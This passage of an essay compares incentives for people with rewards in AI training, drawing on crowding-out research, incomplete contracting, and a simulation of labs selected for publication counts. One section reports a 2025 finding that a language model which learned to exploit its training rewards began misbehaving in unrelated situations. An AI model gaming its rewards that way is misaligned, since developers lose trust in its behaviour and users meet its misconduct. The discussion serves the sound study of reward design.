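The damage can also last. Gneezy warns in *When and Why Incentives (Don’t) Work to Modify Behavior* that an incentive can have the desired effect at first and still weaken people's own motivation after it ends. A review in Japanese by Uno and Takahashi describes another 2000 study by Gneezy and Rustichini, in which a penalty weakened people's own motivation and removing the penalty did not restore it. A policy's weights also stay where training left them when the reward stops, although a developer, unlike an employer, can reload the starting model.

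### When a learned exploit spreads

In models, too, a reward can change more than the behaviour it scores. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a language model which learned to exploit its rewards in training also began to behave badly in unrelated situations. The bad behaviour spread much less when the training instructions presented the exploits as acceptable.

This looks like crowding out, since in both cases the message that comes with an incentive affects behaviour that the incentive doesn't cover. But the causes may differ. Bénabou and Tirole's worker infers something about what the employer privately knows, while the model's behaviour can be explained more simply. Training strengthens whatever produced the successful output, and in the text the model learned from, people who cheat on one thing often behave badly in other ways too. If the instructions permit the trick, using it is following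 instructions, and strengthening that should do less harm elsewhere.

The result weakens the claim that only people are affected by what a reward means. It also gives developers the option of rewriting the task description for every training example. Employers have this option only in part, because workers who were told that skipping checks was fine would probably do fewer checks.

The finding suggests that the covariance rule can miss damage to omitted qualities when a researcher applies it to one task at a time. A trick that barely affects readability on coding problems might affect honesty in conversations that were not part of training. To detect that, a researcher has to measure behaviour well outside the training tasks.

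### The unwritten terms of a contract

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a person who each earn a fixed amount for every box they carry across a room. Their deal is incomplete because it doesn't mention a vase that later appears in the way. The robot knocks the vase over, as in Amodei and colleagues' example, while the person walks around it.

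Their explanation is that the person's contract contains more than its written terms. She knows that if she broke the vase, the employer might charge her for it, fire her or tell others, and she would feel guilty or incompetent. Courts, customs and other people's opinions supply the missing terms. Incomplete contracts are workable because of this, since neither side has to list everything that could go wrong before the work starts.

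A longer list of rules would not give the robot the same ability, because the right answer depends on the circumstances. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield vary the story so that the boxes hold equipment for badly injured patients and nobody cares about the vase. They then make the vase sacred, so that the patients believe breaking it would hinder their recovery. A robot told to disturb as little as possible would get at least one of these cases wrong. The authors therefore propose building systems that predict what a community would condemn and count the predicted disapproval as a loss. They compare this to how people come to see their own conduct as an impartial observer would. Children between the ages of two and three already understand that a rule can apply in one setting but not another.

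One of the paper's own examples shows that norms have limits. A garage pays mechanics for each completed repair, which leads them to mislead customers about the repairs their cars need. These mechanics live among the same courts and customs as the woman with the boxes. Norms probably restrain them less because few customers can judge a diagnosis, whereas anyone can see a broken vase. Norms fill a gap in a contract best when somebody would notice a breach, or when the worker would feel bad about it anyway.

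A language model also knows far more about norms than the box-carrying robot of 2018. It could probably explain why a vase matters, or why a program shouldn't insert a user's text directly into a database command. But a model can know a norm without giving it weight. The disapproval it predicts affects training only if it enters the reward or already shapes what the model does. Rubrics are an attempt to write down the unwritten terms, but like contracts, they are incomplete. The rubric for the question about nursemaid's elbow, for example, left out general accuracy. A doctor paid by the same rubric would presumably have assumed that her answer had to be true.

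The comparison between the robot and the woman is a thought experiment. A real experiment could use the Shenzhen questionnaires. One group of typists would earn money per page, a model would get reward per page, and neither reward would count mistakes. The researchers would secretly measure accuracy before and after introducing these rewards, and would compare the results with those of typists on flat pay and a model trained on some other reward. Matching the strength of the incentives would be hard because money and model reward have no common unit. The researchers could still vary the size of each incentive and compare how accuracy changes. They could then announce a change in the rules and see whether the typists or the model respond before receiving any reward under the new rules.

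### Laboratories that publish more

So far, people have differed from policies because people read and choose. A group of people can also change without anyone choosing to. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates 100 laboratories whose scientists are all honest. Their careers depend on the number of publications, a reward that leaves out rigour.

Each lab puts some level of effort, $e$, between 1 and 100, into avoiding false results. Effort takes time, so the chance that a lab starts a study in a given period is $1 - 0.2\log_{10} e$. It also reduces false positives. If $W$ is the chance of detecting an effect that exists, the chance of "detecting" one that doesn't is

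$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1 + (1 - W)\,e}$$

One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. With $W$ at 0.8, these rules imply the following results per 100 periods for a lab that tests only new hypotheses:

| Effort | Studies | Published results | True | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
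| 15 | 76 | 19.9 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 68.0 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

The least careful lab in the table publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one. Saving time explains only a small part of the difference, because it lets the lab run just 60 per cent more studies. The rest comes from false positives, which the journals can't tell from discoveries. The least careful lab also publishes slightly more true results than the most careful one, but they make up only 8 of its 68 published results.

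All labs start with an effort of 75. In each period, one of the older labs closes, and a new lab copies the methods of the most successful of ten labs drawn at random, sometimes with a small random change. Over a million periods, average effort falls and false results come to dominate the literature. This happens because careless labs leave more successors, even though no lab decides to be less careful.

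This is close to how training changes a policy. Labs correspond to possible outputs, and the number of labs using a method corresponds to an output's probability. The average level of any trait changes according to its covariance with success, a rule biologists call the Price equation. Effort covaries negatively with publications, so it falls, as clarity did at first in the summary-writing example. But the model has no KL penalty to pull labs back towards an effort of 75, which helps explain why effort falls so far.

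In Smaldino and McElreath's model, replication slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it. Labs could repeat published studies, and a lab whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from publishing it. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort ended near its minimum. Some careless labs always avoided a failed replication, and those labs had the most publications.

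Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description. The main results held, but one graph differed because the original code mistakenly ignored each lab's own tendency to replicate. With the error fixed, nearly all studies became replications after about 730,000 periods, and labs later returned to new hypotheses.

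In the model, a replication earns half as much as a new discovery, but journals publish it whatever the result. At an effort of 75, a test of a new hypothesis gives a publishable result only 12.5 per cent of the time, so a replication earns about four times as much on average, leaving aside what happens if others repeat the work. A lab gains nothing by putting more effort into a replication, because the reward doesn't depend on how well it is done. As Kohrt and colleagues point out, effort at first declined because the model rewarded low-effort replications.

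The evidence that real science works like this is weaker than the logic. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. In the social and behavioural sciences, average power to detect small effects was 0.24, with no trend between 1960 and 2011. Persistently low power fits their account and shows that decades of advice to run larger studies had little visible effect. But power didn't decline, and researchers who deliberately ran many small studies to publish more papers would produce the same pattern. Smaldino and McElreath think the reality is probably a mix of selection and strategy.

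The two causes call for different remedies. A researcher who knowingly cuts corners may respond to criticism or shame. One who honestly learned a poor method from a successful supervisor has nothing to feel guilty about, so a norm against cheating won't change what she does. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019) therefore looks at changes to scientific publishing and funding. A developer training a policy is in much the same position. The policy has no intention to cut corners that criticism could change, so the developer has to change which outputs are rewarded.
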